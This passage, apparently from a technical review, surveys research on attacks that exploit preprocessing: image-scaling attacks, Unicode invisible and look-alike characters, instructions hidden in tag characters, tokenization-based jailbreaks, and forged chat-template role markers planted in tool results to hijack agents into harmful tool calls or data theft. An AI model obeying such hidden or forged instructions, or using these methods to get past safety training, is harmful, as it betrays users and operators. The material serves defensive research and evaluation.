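| On the system, with the scaling-aware patterns | 74% | 88% | 90% |

The middle row is an *ablation*, a test that removes one part of a method to see what that part contributes. It shows that attacking the larger image helps little by itself, and that most of the gain comes from directing changes to the pixels that matter.

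These conditions favoured the attacker, because OpenCV's bilinear scaling copies single pixels at a factor of 3. Larger uploads helped even more. In a test on a classifier that detects whether a person's mouth is slightly open, with 10,000 queries and a scaled limit of 2.0, the attack succeeded 10.8% of the time against the model alone, 59.6% with 672-pixel images and 90.4% with 1120-pixel images.

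Gao and colleagues also tried attacking the two components one after the other. They made an ordinary adversarial example for the classifier, then used an image-scaling attack to hide it in the full-size photograph. This worked much less well than the joint attack, which did better with 5,000 queries than the two-step version did with 20,000. Decision-based attacks produce images that only just cross the decision boundary, so small errors in hiding them can push them back across it.

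Gao and colleagues found the same advantage when they attacked Tencent's commercial image-analysis service with 100 photographs, using 3,000 queries and spending $1.18 on each. They counted an attack as successful if it lowered the service's score for the original label from above 50% to below 10%, within a scaled ℓ2 limit of 2.0. The ordinary attack succeeded on 21.8% of images and the scaling-aware attack on 51.7%. Tencent had begun work on a fix after Xiao and colleagues reported image-scaling attacks, but this result suggests that its resizer still gave attackers an advantage.

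### Why four of five scaling defences left the weakness in place

Gao and colleagues then tested five defences against image-scaling attacks. Two were the median and random filters by Quiring and colleagues, who wrote that their defence "prevents all possible attack variants". The other three were detectors that Kim and colleagues proposed in 2021. All five work against attacks that replace one picture with another, but only the random filter removed the advantage that the resizer gave to an attack on the classifier.

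The median filter fails because an adversarial example needs only a small change. Suppose a filter window contains the values 100, 110, 120, 130 and 140, with a median of 120. An attacker who wants to hide a different picture might need a median of 200, and would have to raise three of the five pixels to that value. A median of 125 might be enough to fool a classifier, and the attacker can get it by raising one pixel from 120 to 125. Raising the average by 5 with changes of that size would mean altering all five pixels.

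The median filter seemed to work very well at first because a scaling-aware attack that made no allowance for it got stuck. The attack kept raising a pixel that had already passed its neighbours and no longer affected the median. With 10,000 queries, it succeeded on 19% of images, compared with 33% for the ordinary attack on the model alone. Gao and colleagues then used a weighted average instead of the median to estimate which way to move, while leaving the real filter in place, and the success rate rose to 39.2%.

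The filter still had some value, since the attacker's success rate without it was 74%. But the attacker continued to do better against the whole system than against the model alone, and the gap grew with more queries. At 20,000 queries, the success rate was 67% against the whole system and 53% against the model alone.

The three detectors check for traces of a hidden picture. The first shrinks an image, enlarges it again and measures how much it has changed. The second applies a filter that brings out isolated dark pixels, and the third counts peaks in the image's frequency spectrum. A small adversarial change leaves much weaker traces than a hidden picture does. The first detector could not distinguish the attack images from harmless ones, and their spectra lacked the peaks that a hidden picture produces.

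The random filter copies each source pixel in a 3×3 window to any given position with probability 1/9. Each pixel's expected weight in the result is therefore 1/9, whatever weights the scaler uses. On average, the filter makes any scaler average the whole window, so the attacker gains no more from changing one pixel than another.

Gao and colleagues found no way to gain an advantage from the resizer behind this filter, even in a white-box test. Area scaling and Pillow's bilinear scaling also gave the attack no advantage. The classifier remained as vulnerable as it would be without a resizer.

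Blocking a known attack on one component therefore doesn't show that the weakness behind it is gone. The median filter and the detectors stop attackers from hiding a second photograph, but the scaler still gives some pixels far more influence than others. A defender can check for this remaining weakness by testing whether an attack on the classifier works better against the repaired system than against the model alone. Gao and colleagues recommend using a scaler that is robust by design rather than adding a filter to a vulnerable one.

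### Can preprocessing defend a classifier?

A resizer can disrupt an attack by accident, so a developer might add a preprocessing step as a defence. Researchers proposed many such defences in the 2010s, including JPEG compression, coarser rounding of pixel values, random resizing and programs that redraw the image.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at that year's ICLR, a machine-learning conference, all presented as resistant to white-box attacks. These attacks normally follow the *gradient*, which measures how a small change to each pixel would affect the model's error. Seven of the defences relied on what the paper calls *obfuscated gradients*, meaning that they made the gradient useless without removing the adversarial examples. The paper's new attacks defeated six of these seven completely and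 one partially.

If a preprocessor rounds pixel values to the nearest quarter, then 0.55 and 0.56 both become 0.5. A tiny change to the input usually has no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero and gives the attacker no direction to follow, even though larger changes can still fool the classifier.

Athalye and colleagues get around this with *backward pass differentiable approximation*. In its simplest form, the attacker runs the real preprocessor to see what the classifier receives, but pretends that the preprocessor does nothing when calculating the gradient:

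∇ₓ f(t(x)) ≈ ∇f(z), evaluated at z = t(x).

Here *f* stands for the model's numerical scores rather than its final label. The approximation works when *t(x)* is close to *x*, which it must be for the defence to leave ordinary photographs intact. For randomized defences, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws, using the expectation-over-transformation method described in NIST's taxonomy.

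One of the nine papers tested five image transformations, including JPEG compression, and reported that the strongest kept accuracy above 60% under attack. Athalye and colleagues reduced that accuracy to 0%. They also reduced accuracy from 32.8% to 0% for a defence that randomly resized and padded each image. The two defences that didn't obfuscate gradients were forms of adversarial training, which changes the model.

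The paper lists warning signs that a defence only obstructs the attacker's search. For example, a black-box attack may succeed more often than a white-box one, even though the white-box attacker knows more. An attack with no limit on how much it can change an image may also fail on some images, even though the attacker could replace the whole picture.

Decision-based attacks don't use the model's gradient directly, but preprocessing can still mislead an evaluator who relies on them, much as it can with gradient-based attacks. Sitawarin and colleagues cite earlier findings that a little random noise hampered all existing decision-based attacks, although such defences are largely ineffective against white-box attackers.

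Simple preprocessing has had similar results against recent attacks on AI agents that read screenshots and act on them. *MissClick* (2026) describes an attack that makes such agents click in the wrong place. JPEG compression and blurring each cut its success rate on one model from 75% to below 21%, but the attack wasn't designed to withstand either step, and the paper warns that the result doesn't establish robustness against one that is. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites another attack, in which JPEG compression reduced the success rate from 93.3% to 21.6%. When the attackers optimized their images to survive compression, the rate rose to 53.3%, still well below the rate without compression.

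Preprocessing can also have no effect. *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (2026) tests images designed to show a model different content at different resolutions. The attack succeeded 68% of the time without a defence and between 67% and 69% of the time with generic preprocessing.

A more elaborate defence is the *diffusion purifier*, which adds noise to an image and then uses an image-generating model to remove the noise, ideally along with the attacker's changes. Lin and colleagues tested one on an agent that chooses among five products on a shopping page. Against attackers who didn't know about the purifier, the agent kept 85% accuracy. It kept at most 40% with simpler steps, such as JPEG compression, that reduced accuracy on untouched pages no more than the purifier did.

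Attackers find it harder to calculate a gradient through these purifiers. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) finds that pretending the preprocessor does nothing still works fairly well for blurring and JPEG compression, which change ordinary images only slightly, but much less well for diffusion purifiers, which change images more. Attackers with enough memory can still calculate the gradient properly, so this difficulty doesn't make the purifiers secure. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) presents a way to do this with less memory, and describes purification defences as particularly susceptible to attacks that use accurate gradients.

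An attacker can use preprocessing to trigger the attack. Zou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CAA*, add two perturbations to a photograph: a coarse one that misleads classifiers and a fine one that cancels its effect. Resizing and JPEG compression remove much of the fine perturbation, so the coarse one can mislead the classifier. Before preprocessing, adversarially trained classifiers labelled more than 84% of these images correctly on average. After preprocessing, the attack fooled robust models 96.3% of the time. A service that screens the uploaded file could therefore approve an image that its pipeline then makes adversarial, so the screening has to examine the version the model receives.

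## Do invisible and look-alike characters expose a weakness in the language model?

As with images, an attacker can change text in ways that people don't notice but that alter the model's input. For example, adding invisible characters or swapping letters for look-alikes may cause a moderation system to miss an insult that every reader can see. For classifiers and translators, the evidence points mostly to a weakness in the pipeline, because software can undo the change before the model runs. Chat models that can read invisible text pose a further problem because they may also follow instructions hidden in it.

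### How identical-looking text can differ

Unicode gives each character a number, its *code point*, and a font supplies the shape on screen. Different code points can share a shape, and some have no shape at all. In *Bad Characters*, Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021) distinguish four ways to exploit this:

| Change | A person sees | The software receives |
|---|---|---|
| Invisible character | hate | ha, a zero-width space, te |
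| Look-alike letter | paypal | paypal with a Cyrillic а |
| Direction control | account 1234 | account, a right-to-left control, 4321 |
| Deletion control | fool | fo, x, a backspace, ol |

Direction control characters let writers mix English with right-to-left languages such as Arabic and Hebrew. When Boucher and colleagues used one in a request to send money to account 1234, a translation model produced a French sentence naming account 4321.

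Deletion controls are harder to use. Most systems don't copy deleted text to the clipboard, so the attacker has to submit the raw characters. Invisible and look-alike characters are easier to deliver. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) confirmed that they even survive transmission by text message on Android and iOS.

How these characters affect a model depends on how the software splits text. The table shows what can happen to the word "hate" when the vocabulary contains neither the zero-width space nor the Cyrillic letter. The last row differs because splitting into word pieces usually leaves nothing unknown.

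| Method of splitting | Ordinary "hate" | With a zero-width space | With a Cyrillic а |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole words, unknown ones marked | hate | unknown | unknown |
| Whole words, unknown ones dropped | hate | nothing | nothing |
| Characters, unknown ones marked | h, a, t, e | h, a, unknown, t, e | h, unknown, t, e |
| Characters, unknown ones dropped | h, a, t, e | h, a, t, e | h, t, e |
| Word pieces | hate | ha, zero-width space, te | h, Cyrillic а, te |

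In a toy word-piece tokenizer, an invisible or look-alike character might change "hate" from the single id 5210 to the three ids 71, 940 and 318. Most of the letters are still there, but the model no longer receives the token it learned to associate with hatred.

### The first experiments

Pajola and Conti tested zero-width characters on 12 commercial text services from Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft. They took 1,094 hateful tweets and picked out the negative words with a free sentiment tool. They made two versions of each tweet, one with a single zero-width character in the middle of each negative word and another with one between every pair of letters. The attack affected 11 of the 12 services, eight of them strongly.

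The table gives median scores for toxicity, offensiveness or negativity, where 1 is the highest:

| Service | Original tweets | One character per negative word | Characters between all letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Perspective | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Microsoft Content Moderator | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| Amazon Comprehend | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Google Cloud Natural Language | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
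| IBM Watson Natural Language Understanding | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| Microsoft Text Analytics | 0.95 | 0.24 | 0.05 |

The companies don't reveal how these services split text, so Pajola and Conti also trained their own classifiers to tell positive tweets from negative ones. A recurrent neural network that read whole words mistook about 7% of the original negative tweets for positive ones, and about 38% after the attack inserted one character per negative word. The same kind of network did no worse under attack when it read single characters and dropped unknown ones, making this mistake on 5.3% of the original tweets and 3.7% of the altered ones. This is good evidence that text handling caused most of the difference, though it isn't a perfect substitution test because each network had to learn its own weights.

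The attack also worked on the free sentiment tool VaderSentiment, which looks words up in a rated list instead of using a neural network. Adding one character to each negative word reduced its median negativity score from 0.35 to 0, and removing the characters restored the scores. The drop is unsurprising because the same tool was used to select those words, but it shows that the attack doesn't need a learned weakness.

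Boucher and colleagues tested all four kinds of change on five open-source models and three commercial services. Their program, which needed only the model's outputs, started with random changes to a sentence, submitted the altered versions, and repeatedly combined and kept the ones that worked best. A budget of five allowed five changes, such as adding five invisible characters or replacing five letters.

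All eight systems were vulnerable to at least some of the changes. On a model that decides whether one sentence follows from another, the attacker got a chosen answer up to 80.0% of the time with five changes. About a third of these attempts would have succeeded without any change, because the attacker tried for each of the three possible answers in turn, including the correct one. The attack's success rate reached 90.2% on a model that finds names in text and 79.2% on one that identifies emotions. Attacks built for Google's translator also worked on Microsoft's, and vice versa, though these tests used only 20 sentences.

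Invisible characters had no effect on three of the models. Boucher and colleagues suggest that these models either had been trained on text containing such characters or had tokenizers that ignored them. They thought the tokenizer was the more likely explanation for the toxicity model. A researcher could distinguish the two explanations by printing the token ids, since a tokenizer that ignores the characters produces the same ids with and without them.

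Search engines had a similar problem. A Google search for "The meaning of life" returned about 990 million results, but the same phrase with 250 invisible characters returned none until the researchers reported it. In *Boosting Big Brother*, Boucher, Pajola and colleagues later manipulated results on both Google and Bing.

*Bad Characters* mostly attacks correct implementations of Unicode, so these failures usually involve no bug under the specification test. The weakness comes from combining two programs that each work as intended. One displays the text, and the other processes the underlying code points as if they matched what the reader sees.

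### Attacking human writing as well

AI-text detectors, which estimate whether a machine wrote a document, are easy targets for these attacks. *Attacking Neural Text Detectors* (2020) replaced every "e" and "a" in machine-written texts with Cyrillic look-alikes, and one detector then recognized only 0.26% of them as machine-written. Tests like this compare altered machine text with unaltered human text. But human writing also passes through grammar checkers and formatting tools, and a person whose text contains odd characters may be falsely accused of using AI.

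In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, Shill and Nandi (2026) tested nine detectors on altered versions of both human and machine text. They used 1,440 human and 720 machine documents from RAID, a collection of English text, each with 11 altered versions. They repeated the study on the same number of documents from a second English collection, DetectRL.

They set each detector's threshold so that it flagged about 1% of unaltered human documents, using half of those documents to choose the threshold and the other half to check it. They also measured AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen machine text a higher score than a randomly chosen human text. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. If *S* is the detector's score, *H* and *M* are the human and machine texts, and the subscript *a* marks the altered versions, the usual and the two-sided measures are

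AUROC₁ = AUROC(S(H), S(Mₐ)) and AUROC₂ = AUROC(S(Hₐ), S(Mₐ)).

One simple detector scores a document by how predictable its words are to a language model, since machine text tends to be more predictable. Its AUROC on unaltered RAID text was 0.752. Inserting zero-width characters into only the machine text raised the AUROC to 0.996, but inserting them into the human text as well lowered it to 0.576. The detector had reached 0.996 by separating texts with inserted characters from texts without them, so that score is little evidence that it can tell who wrote a text.

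At the fixed threshold, this detector flagged 98% of the altered human documents as machine-written, and on DetectRL it flagged all 1,440. The insertion was so heavy that it left no three-character sequence of the original intact, so a few stray characters from a copied web page would probably have a smaller effect.

Across both collections, the usual measure showed an apparent improvement in 39 of 162 combinations of detector and attack. None of these improvements remained significant when the researchers altered both kinds of text.

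Zero-width characters significantly reduced the two-sided AUROC of all nine detectors on RAID, to between 0.47 and 0.65, but the kind of error depended on the detector. Two trained classifiers stopped flagging anything, so they missed all the machine text. Another detector, Fast-DetectGPT, flagged 2% of the altered human documents when it used GPT-Neo as its language model, and 99.9% when it used a pair of Falcon models that were more accurate on ordinary text. The pipeline delivered altered text to every detector, and what each model had learned determined whether the detector missed machine text or flagged human text.

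### Why reversing the change helps locate the fault

Shill and Nandi then cleaned the altered documents before the detectors read them. Their program removed zero-width characters, replaced look-alikes using a table of 47 pairs, and applied NFKC, the looser Unicode normalization form. They did not change the detectors or their thresholds.

| | Zero-width characters | Look-alike letters | Synonyms |
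|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the original before cleaning | 0.000 | 0.118 | 0.689 |
| Similarity after cleaning | 0.999 | 0.988 | 0.688 |
| Documents restored exactly | 97% | 31% | 0% |

Cleaning restored 97% of the zero-width documents byte for byte. The other 3% differed only because NFKC also changed characters that were in the original. All nine detectors returned to their normal performance, and the false-accusation rate of the word-predictability detector fell from 0.985 to 0.010.

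Most look-alike documents did not match exactly because the table lacked one Cyrillic letter that resembles a capital I. This made little practical difference, since the detectors recovered 86% to 104% of their usual detection rate.

The exact matches are stronger evidence than a lower attack success rate. Once cleaning makes the altered document identical to the original, any deterministic detector must give both the same score.

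Synonym substitutions can't be reversed in this way. The synonym attack replaced about a fifth of the words with others of similar meaning. If a text contains "large", a program can't tell that it replaced "big", and both are ordinary English words that the pipeline should deliver unchanged. Binoculars, a detector that compares two language models' predictions, caught 74% of the unaltered machine texts but only 30% of those altered with synonyms.

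This failure meets the definition of a model weakness because it remains when the pipeline delivers the text faithfully. The choice of detector also mattered much more here. The seven detectors that rely on word probabilities lost between 0.167 and 0.290 in AUROC, while the two trained classifiers lost 0.008 and 0.028. The classifiers' small losses suggest that the altered texts still contained evidence of machine authorship, which the other detectors did not use.

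Some attacks exploit both a pipeline bug and a model weakness. DetectRL's look-alike attack also replaces words, and after the text was cleaned, detectors recovered only 16% to 91% of their usual detection rate.

In *Antares-Smaug*, Khan and Akhil P (2026) found a similar contrast by testing two kinds of repair. They attacked Laya, a model that reads a text and chooses from a list of answers. Some attacks added sentences telling it which answer to choose, while others changed only the characters. Adding a zero-width space after every character made one version of Laya fail on 72% of the texts it had previously got right.

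A broad cleaning program reduced the success rate of the Unicode attacks on this version from 34.9% to 1.5%. Additional training on attacked examples lowered it by only about 3 percentage points. Training worked better against the misleading sentences. It reduced the success rate of those with new wording from 33% to 3%, whereas the cleaning program reduced it from 36.8% to 15.5%. The examples were synthetic, and the people who wrote the broad program knew which attacks it would face. A narrower program, whose only rules for unusual characters covered zero-width spaces and Cyrillic look-alikes, still let 23.7% of the Unicode attacks succeed.

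### Could this still be a model weakness?

People can read text full of look-alike letters with little difficulty, so a good model arguably should be able to as well. *Text Processing Like Humans Do* (2019) traces the difference between people and language systems to how the systems represent characters. They generally have no built-in information about which characters look alike, so a Latin "a" and a Cyrillic "а" can be as unrelated in the system as "a" and "q". If the tokenizer keeps the two letters distinct, a better model could learn that they are interchangeable in an English word.

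Training can teach a model some robustness to invisible and look-alike characters. In *DeBERTa-ConPara*, Mady, Li and colleagues (2026) trained AI-text detectors on either raw or normalized text, then tested them with and without normalization. The table shows how many attacked machine texts the detectors caught at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of human texts.

| Training text | Text at the time of use | Look-alikes caught | Zero-width texts caught |
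|---|---|---|---|
| Normalized | Raw | 11.05% | 1.12% |
| Raw | Raw | 85.78% | 73.80% |
| Raw | Normalized | 96.98% | 96.98% |

The raw training set contained attacked examples, and a detector trained on it learned to handle most of them. Normalizing the input at the time of use brought the detection rate for both attacks to 96.98%, the same as for unaltered text.

Normalizing the training set made altered documents identical to their originals, and the software then discarded the duplicates. This removed 35.4% of a sample of 1,892 documents, so the comparison between raw and normalized training also reflects a difference in the amount of data. The researchers trained each version only once, and three runs of one version differed by as much as 10.68 points on the overall detection rate. The 11-point gain for look-alikes is therefore less certain than the larger differences.

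Training on raw text and normalizing at the time of use worked best. On two other collections that contained no Unicode attacks, this normalization made almost no difference to accuracy. It also fixes the problem without retraining and can work on models from other developers.

These results show that the model is part of the problem, since a detector with suitable training resisted much of the attack. But normalization worked better, and it doesn't require the model to learn every way of writing the same word. It therefore seems reasonable to treat the problem as a pipeline weakness that a better model can partly offset.

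### What normalization can damage

Text normalization covers several operations, and the wrong one can have no effect on the attack. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, Creanga and Dinu (2026) replaced 20% of the characters in machine-written texts with look-alikes. 41% of the texts then evaded a detector, both before and after NFKC normalization. NFKC merges variants that Unicode treats as compatible, but it doesn't change a Cyrillic "а", which is a separate letter. A table that converted common look-alikes to Latin letters reduced evasion to 2%.

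A larger table isn't necessarily better. The Unicode Consortium publishes a list of easily confused characters, with 1,861 entries that point to basic keyboard characters. Shill and Nandi compared it with their own table of 47:

| | Table of 47 | Unicode list |
|---|---|---|
| Look-alikes reversed in RAID | 99.3% | 99.9% |
| Look-alikes reversed in DetectRL | 61.8% | 98.0% |
| Unaltered RAID documents changed | 2.8% | 15.3% |
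| Detectors with more false accusations on unaltered human text | 0 of 9 | 4 of 9 |

The larger list maps many characters to the same letter, including some that people use for good reason. It can also choose the wrong letter, for example by turning a look-alike of a capital I into a lower-case l. The detectors recovered between 80% and 105% of their usual detection rate with this list, no better than with the small table. But the small table covered nearly all the characters that RAID's attack uses, so choosing between the two is harder for a developer who doesn't know which characters an attacker will use.

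The problem is worse outside English. A program that uses the small table would change the last two letters of the Russian word "нос" (nose) to a Latin "o" and "c" but leave the first in Cyrillic, producing the kind of mixed word an attacker might write. The narrower program by Khan and Akhil P avoids this by replacing Cyrillic letters only in words that otherwise use the Latin alphabet.

Some invisible characters are also necessary. *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (2024) explains that the zero-width non-joiner keeps apart two characters that would otherwise join. Persian spelling uses it inside many ordinary words. The zero-width joiner combines several symbols into one emoji, such as a family. Removing accents can also change a word's meaning, as when "résumé" becomes "resume".

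Shill and Nandi, Creanga and Dinu, and Mady and colleagues all tested only English text, so their evidence that cleaning reduces accuracy only slightly doesn't extend to Persian or Russian. Khan and Akhil P included 120 items in other languages and found no overall loss of accuracy with their broad program on the version of Laya described above, but the test was small.

Boucher and colleagues suggest adding necessary invisible characters to the model's vocabulary instead of deleting them. For direction controls, they recommend software that puts the characters in the order a reader would see. A moderation service can also avoid some of the damage from cleaning text by cleaning only the copy its classifier reads and publishing the original. This is harder for a translation system, because the characters may affect the meaning of the text.

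Another option is to draw the text as an image and read it back with character-recognition software, so that the model's input matches what a person sees. When Boucher and colleagues tested this on a translation model, it stopped every attack that used invisible characters, direction controls or deletions, and most of those that used look-alikes. However, it lowered the translation score for ordinary text by 6.2%, because the recognition software sometimes misread it.

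### If the model can read the hidden text

Invisible characters can carry a hidden message as well as prevent a model from recognizing visible words. Unicode contains a set of invisible *tag characters* that correspond to ordinary letters, digits and punctuation. An attacker could use them to hide a sentence in a document that a user asks a chat assistant to summarize.

A model can follow hidden text only if the tokenizer preserves the hidden characters and the model has learned what they stand for, which it could do from training data that contains them. Khan and Akhil P included text hidden in tag characters among their attacks, but they measured only whether Laya stopped answering correctly, not whether it followed the hidden text.

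If a chat model follows a message hidden in tag characters, the pipeline has a problem because it let the message through, and the model has a separate problem because it followed the message. The same is true of instructions hidden in a web page. Removing tag characters before tokenization would keep the hidden message from reaching the model, but it wouldn't change how the model responds to the same sentence in visible letters.

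The ability to read hidden characters isn't itself the weakness. It helps a moderation model catch insults that contain zero-width characters, and a chat model could use it to warn the user that a document contains text people can't see. The model in Trail of Bits' image-scaling attack had no sign that the user hadn't seen the text. A chat model that reads hidden characters, however, may receive different token ids for visible and invisible letters, which would give it some evidence that the message is hidden. Ignoring that evidence would be a further model weakness.

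A researcher can test whether a hidden instruction reaches the model separately from whether the model obeys it, by presenting the same harmless instruction hidden, hidden with cleaning switched on, and visible. In an invented example, the model follows the instruction in 40% of the hidden cases, none of the cleaned cases and 45% of the visible ones. Cleaning has blocked the hidden instructions, but the model is at least as likely to obey visible ones. If the visible rate were instead close to zero, the model would have learned to resist ordinary instructions in documents but not the same instructions in tag characters, and the developers would need to extend its training as well as remove the characters.

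## Is the tokenizer part of the model?

The tokenizer could reasonably count as part of the preprocessor *t* or as part of the model. Like an image decoder or a resizer, it is ordinary code that runs before inference, and a programmer can change it without touching the model's weights. But a developer can't replace it as freely as a resizer, because training fits the weights to one vocabulary.

The first layer of a language model is a table with a list of learned numbers, called a *vector*, for each token id. If 5210 stands for "hate", training shapes vector 5210 to reflect how people use that word. If the model were then given a tokenizer that assigns 5210 to "ship", it would process every "ship" as "hate". An unfamiliar resizer usually lowers an image classifier's accuracy by a few points at most, whereas an unfamiliar numbering would turn all text into nonsense. In *TokenBreak*, Schulz,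 Yeung and Evans (2025) found that some text classifiers' errors vary with the type of tokenizer they use, and called this a "model-level vulnerability" because each model family comes with its own type.

The tokenizer's code determines which token ids the model receives, and the trained weights determine how the model responds to them. An attack on tokenization can exploit either the code or the weights, and the evidence on unusual segmentations and forged role markers helps to distinguish the two cases.

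### Many ways to split a string

Byte-pair encoding tokenizes new text by applying its learned merges in a fixed order, so the same string always produces the same tokens, called its *canonical* tokenization. The vocabulary usually allows other tokenizations of the same string. *Adversarial Tokenization* (Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck, 2025) gives the example of "penguin", which the Llama 3 tokenizer splits into "p" and "enguin", although "peng" and "uin" are also in its vocabulary.

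A tokenizer could cut a string of *n* characters in *n* − 1 places. If every possible piece were in the vocabulary, the string would have 2ⁿ⁻¹ segmentations, all of which decode to the same text. That is four for "cat", 64 for "penguin" and more than half a million for a 20-character phrase. Real vocabularies contain far fewer pieces, but the number of segmentations still grows exponentially with length.

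Models handle unusual segmentations surprisingly well. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested three instruction-tuned models on 20 benchmarks, with the questions split either at random or into single characters. The models had not encountered such segmentations in training. The table shows how much of their normal performance they kept on average.

| Model | Random segmentation | Single characters |
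|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

Some unusual segmentations even helped. The Llama 3.1 tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so it splits 1000000 into 100, 000 and 0. Grouping them from the right, as people do with commas, raised the model's accuracy on ten-digit addition and subtraction from 36.5% to 70.2%.

This tolerance comes from instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. When given text split into single characters, models without instruction tuning produced misspelled nonsense, although some of it showed that they had understood the request. Zheng and colleagues suggest that both kinds of model treat the odd segmentation as bad spelling, but that only the models without instruction tuning imitate it.

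A model can understand an unusual segmentation without applying its safety training to it. Geh and colleagues used a search that made small changes to the segmentation of a harmful request, without changing its wording, and kept those that made a compliant answer more likely. They scored each response from 0 to 1 by how fully it answered the request. On one standard set of requests, the average score rose from 0.023 to 0.275 for Llama 3, from 0.020 to 0.150 for Gemma 2 and from 0.015 to 0.214 for OLMo 2. They propose that pretraining uses so much text that a word's meaning spreads to many of its segmentations, while safety training uses far less text and covers only the canonical one.

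The attacker has to submit token ids directly. A service can defend against this by accepting only text, which it tokenizes canonically, or by converting submitted ids back to text and tokenizing it again. That conversion can lose information because some vocabularies contain several ids for the same string (Gemma 2's has 8,381 such pairs). Neither defense helps if the attacker runs an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) on their own computer.

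A perfect model would refuse a harmful request however it was split into tokens, so this is a model weakness. An ordinary text-only pipeline happens to keep attackers from exploiting it. With image scaling, by contrast, the pipeline creates the vulnerability.

### How typed text becomes a genuine role marker

Before splitting text into subwords, the tokenizer looks for a short list of strings that represent reserved tokens, such as the one that opens a system message, and replaces each with its reserved id. It does this wherever the string occurs, so a user can forge a role marker by typing its string.

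Yang, Jang and Lim (2026), in *Nameless Tokenization*, trace the problem to software that uses the same function to encode the template, which has to produce reserved ids, and the messages, which should never produce them. Open-weight models come with their marker strings, so attackers don't have to guess them. Yang and colleagues audited 256 widely downloaded chat tokenizers, and every one converted a marker typed in a user's message into the reserved id.

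*Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) describes modern special tokens as markers that only the template can introduce. Some hosted services enforce this intended design by rejecting messages that contain special-token strings, but the audit shows that open-weight tokenizers don't enforce it by default. A developer who relies on the intended design without changing the default therefore has a bug in the application, even if the tokenizer library works as documented.

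The risk is greatest for agents, which call software tools and read the results. These results may include web pages or emails that strangers wrote. *ChatInject* (2025) wrapped hostile instructions in the model's own chat template and placed them in tool results. This raised the attack success rate for every model tested, though only slightly for Grok-2, whose template has no strong role markers.

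A forged marker looks like a message boundary and carries the reserved id. Either property could explain this effect, and *ChatInject* didn't separate them.

### The same text with different token ids

Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, changed the token ids while keeping the text identical. One of Qwen3's role markers has twelve characters, which a tokenizer can encode as one reserved token or as six ordinary ones. Anyone who inspects the request or the log sees the same characters in both cases.

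In their threat model, the attacker controls only the text of one tool result. The defender runs the tokenizer and so chooses the token ids. Each test case comes from InjecAgent, a benchmark in which an agent works on a user's request and receives a simulated tool result containing the attacker's instruction. The attack succeeds if the agent's next response calls the tool the attacker named.

The forged text pretends to end the tool result and start a system message containing the instruction. Zhan and colleagues presented it in four ways:

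- **Reserved** uses the tokenizer's default behaviour, so the forged markers become reserved ids.
- **Split** encodes the same markers as ordinary subwords.
- **Matched** keeps the reserved ids but splits ordinary words elsewhere in the tool result, until the prompt has as many tokens as in Split.
- **Plaintext** replaces the markers with plain role labels, such as the word "System" and a colon.

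Matched is needed because Split changes two things. It removes the reserved ids, and it adds between 7 and 33 tokens. If a Reserved prompt has 500 tokens and its Split version has 516, some of the difference in behaviour might come from the extra 16. The Matched version also has 516 tokens, so comparing it with Split isolates the effect of the reserved ids:

Δ = ASR(Matched) − ASR(Split),

where ASR is the attack success rate. The table gives the results for 400 cases of each attack type. "Harm" means that the instruction called a harmful tool, and "theft" that it sent the user's data to the attacker. Rates are percentages and Δ is in percentage points.

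| Model and attack | Reserved | Matched | Split | Plaintext | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, harm | 84.8 | 83.4 | 75.3 | 20.4 | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, theft | 90.9 | 90.0 | 89.5 | 41.6 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, harm | 98.2 | 97.8 | 39.7 | 51.6 | 58.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, theft | 99.5 | 99.2 | 49.1 | 53.4 | 50.2 |
| GLM-4.5, harm | 71.5 | 71.1 | 11.1 | 0.0 | 60.0 |
| GLM-4.5, theft | 92.3 | 92.7 | 27.2 | 8.0 | 65.5 |
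| Seed-OSS-36B, harm | 85.0 | 84.8 | 26.2 | 31.1 | 58.6 |
| Seed-OSS-36B, theft | 76.9 | 78.6 | 39.3 | 57.8 | 39.3 |

The extra tokens made almost no difference, since the Matched condition stayed within 1.7 points of the Reserved condition throughout. Removing the reserved ids lowered the attacker's score by 39 to 66 points on three of the four model families. Without those ids, the forged markers worked less well than plain role labels on Llama-3.1 and Seed-OSS-36B.

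The result was different on Qwen3-8B, where Split's success rate at triggering harmful tools was still 55 points higher than Plaintext's, so most of the attack's strength came from how the markers looked. Capitalizing one letter in each marker, which kept the length and number of tokens the same, lowered the attack's success rate by 39 points on this model but by less than 10 on the others.

Qwen3-8B normally writes out its reasoning before it acts. When Zhan and colleagues suppressed the reasoning, Split's success rate at triggering harmful tools fell from 75.3% to 35.8%, while the rates with reserved ids rose slightly, so Δ grew from 8 points to 50. Without the reserved ids, the model apparently has to infer from the text that a new message has begun, and it often uses its reasoning to do so.

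The gap also appeared in AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives agents multi-step tasks and tests whether the attacker's goal was reached. It was 10.3 points for Qwen3-8B and 6.8 for the larger Qwen3-32B. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, splitting the markers reduced the attack's success rate on Llama-3.1 from 22.5% to 6.7%, and the agent completed the user's own task about as often as before.

### Why an earlier experiment found no effect

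*Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* (2026) had already compared reserved and split markers on Qwen3-8B. Splitting the markers into single characters lowered the probability of the attacker's tool call only from 100.00% to 99.99%. The paper concluded that the attack relied on tag-like syntax rather than particular special tokens.

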